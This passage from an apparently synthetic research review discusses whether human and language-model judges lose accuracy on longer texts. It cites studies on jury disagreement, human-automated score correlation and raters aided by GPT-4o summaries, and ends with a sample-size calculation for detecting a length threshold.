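Two other studies measured agreement at different lengths, and both found only small changes. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) used two juries of five language models, one of large models and one of small ones, to decide whether AI responses met specific criteria. It divided 429 criterion decisions at a response length of 1,143 characters, or roughly 190 words.

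| | Shorter responses | Longer responses |
|---|---|---|
| Large models split 3–2 | 6.5% | 10.8% |
| Small models split 3–2 | 24.5% | 36.6% |

The increase is uncertain. In a statistical model that accounted for which AI system wrote the response, an increase of one standard deviation in length (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied the odds of greater disagreement by 1.10, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.47, which includes no effect. Going from 590 to 2,215 characters raised the predicted share of 3–2 splits from 8% to 9% for large models and from 30% to 34% for small ones. The choice of judges mattered far more than response length. The researchers had no human or reference labels, so it isn't clear whether the juries were also wrong more often about longer responses.

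In *DeepRepoQA*, human and automated scores correlated at about 0.98 in the two shorter groups of answers and at 0.92 above 300 words. A sudden drop at 300 words would produce this pattern, but so would a gradual decline starting there, because the last group has no upper limit.

Different systems also wrote the short and long answers. Three of the six systems produced only about 90 to 200 tokens per question, so they probably wrote most of the answers under 100 words. Their average scores spanned 11 points out of 100, while the averages of the other three, which were agents that searched the code step by step, were within 6 points of each other. This makes it more likely that the drop to 0.92 reflects a narrower range of quality among the longer answers. The gap between human and automated scores also didn't grow with length. The automated judges scored answers lower than people did by 4.9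 points in the shortest group, 1.2 in the middle group and 3.1 in the longest.

### Why people may be different

Automated judges and people probably lose accuracy on long texts for different reasons. A language model processes every word and doesn't get tired or bored, so the limited-time model doesn't apply to it. If Domhan and Zhu are right, their automated judges reported fewer errors on long texts because of the kind of replies the judges had learned to write, and further training largely corrected this. There is no reason to expect people to have the same limit, and researchers can't retrain them in the same way.

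People can also adapt in ways these judges couldn't, by searching a report for its most important claims, going back to an earlier page or looking up a source. Two people may stop reading at very different points, whereas a model that accepts at most 32,000 tokens has the same limit every time.

Results for automated judges go out of date quickly. In 2025, GPT-4o's ranking accuracy fell between 507 and 2,713 tokens. In 2026, GPT-5.6's performance stayed level up to 64,000 tokens on a different task. Neither result shows the length at which a person's accuracy would fall.

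### The length at which people stop reading

One sudden change in practice is that researchers stop relying on people to read the whole output once it passes some length. Nearly three quarters of the summarization papers that Krishna and colleagues surveyed had no human judgements of long summaries, and people judging longer texts often have automated help.

Quan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Language models can self-lengthen to generate long texts*, trained models to write up to 8,000 words. To compare their method with others, they chose 15 responses per method, spread evenly between 2,000 and 8,000 words, and had several people rate each response from 1 to 10. Because the responses were long, the researchers also gave raters GPT-4o's summary of each one, about 400 words long, and its analysis of the response's strengths and weaknesses. They told raters that this material was "for reference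 only" and to judge independently.

The raters may have read every response in full. At 250 words a minute, reading the 15 responses from one method would take about five hours, while reading the summaries would take less than half an hour. A rater in a hurry had a strong reason to rely on the summary, which could leave out a false number in the middle of an 8,000-word text. All raters also saw the same analysis, which could raise their agreement whether or not GPT-4o was right, as in the model of raters who rely on a common cue.

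Quan and colleagues had people judge some long texts with automated help, but they used GPT-4o alone to score quality in the final comparison of trained models.

Experts' pay is another indication of how much checking is possible. Chen, Dong and colleagues paid experts about $2,260 to judge 640 documents for their new dataset of research reports, or about $3.50 per document. At that price, an expert might read a 10,000-token report but could hardly check its claims, since the *DeepFact* experts took about 17 minutes to check a single claim.

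If accuracy does collapse at several thousand words, these practices would make the collapse hard to see, because studies of texts that long rarely measure what unaided people miss. A sudden drop in ratings wouldn't show that accuracy had collapsed, because the texts themselves can get worse. In a pilot study, Quan and colleagues forced existing models to write longer by changing how they generate text. People's ratings of quality fell markedly past 2,000 words, but the raters may have been just as accurate as before.

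### What data would reveal a threshold

To identify a threshold, researchers need to test at least two lengths below it, to show that accuracy was steady, and at least two above it, to show that accuracy has stopped falling. That takes four lengths if they know roughly where the threshold is, and five or more if they don't. The errors must be the same at every length, because harder errors in the longer texts would look like a sudden drop in accuracy. Each rater must see a given error at only one length, because a rater who has found it once will recognize it again.

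The number of trials is the main obstacle. Suppose the true accuracy is 70% at one length and 60% at the next, about the fall in the limited-time model from 40 to 80 claims. For a two-sided test at the 5% level to detect it four times out of five, the number of verdicts needed at each length is

[1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / 0.1² ≈ 356

Here 0.65 is the average of the two accuracies and 0.1 is the difference between them. Five lengths would require 1,780 verdicts. Detecting a collapse from 70% to 50% takes only about 93 verdicts per length, but detecting a fall from 70% to 65% takes almost 1,400. A study just large enough to detect a collapse will therefore miss most gradual declines, and readers could wrongly conclude from its flat results that accuracy stays steady until the collapse.

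These numbers apply only if the verdicts are independent. If each rater gives ten verdicts at a length, and differences between raters account for 10% of the variation, the number of verdicts needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, from 356 to about 676. Friedman and colleagues' experiment had 360 verdicts across all three lengths, and only 168 of them were about explanations with a planted error.
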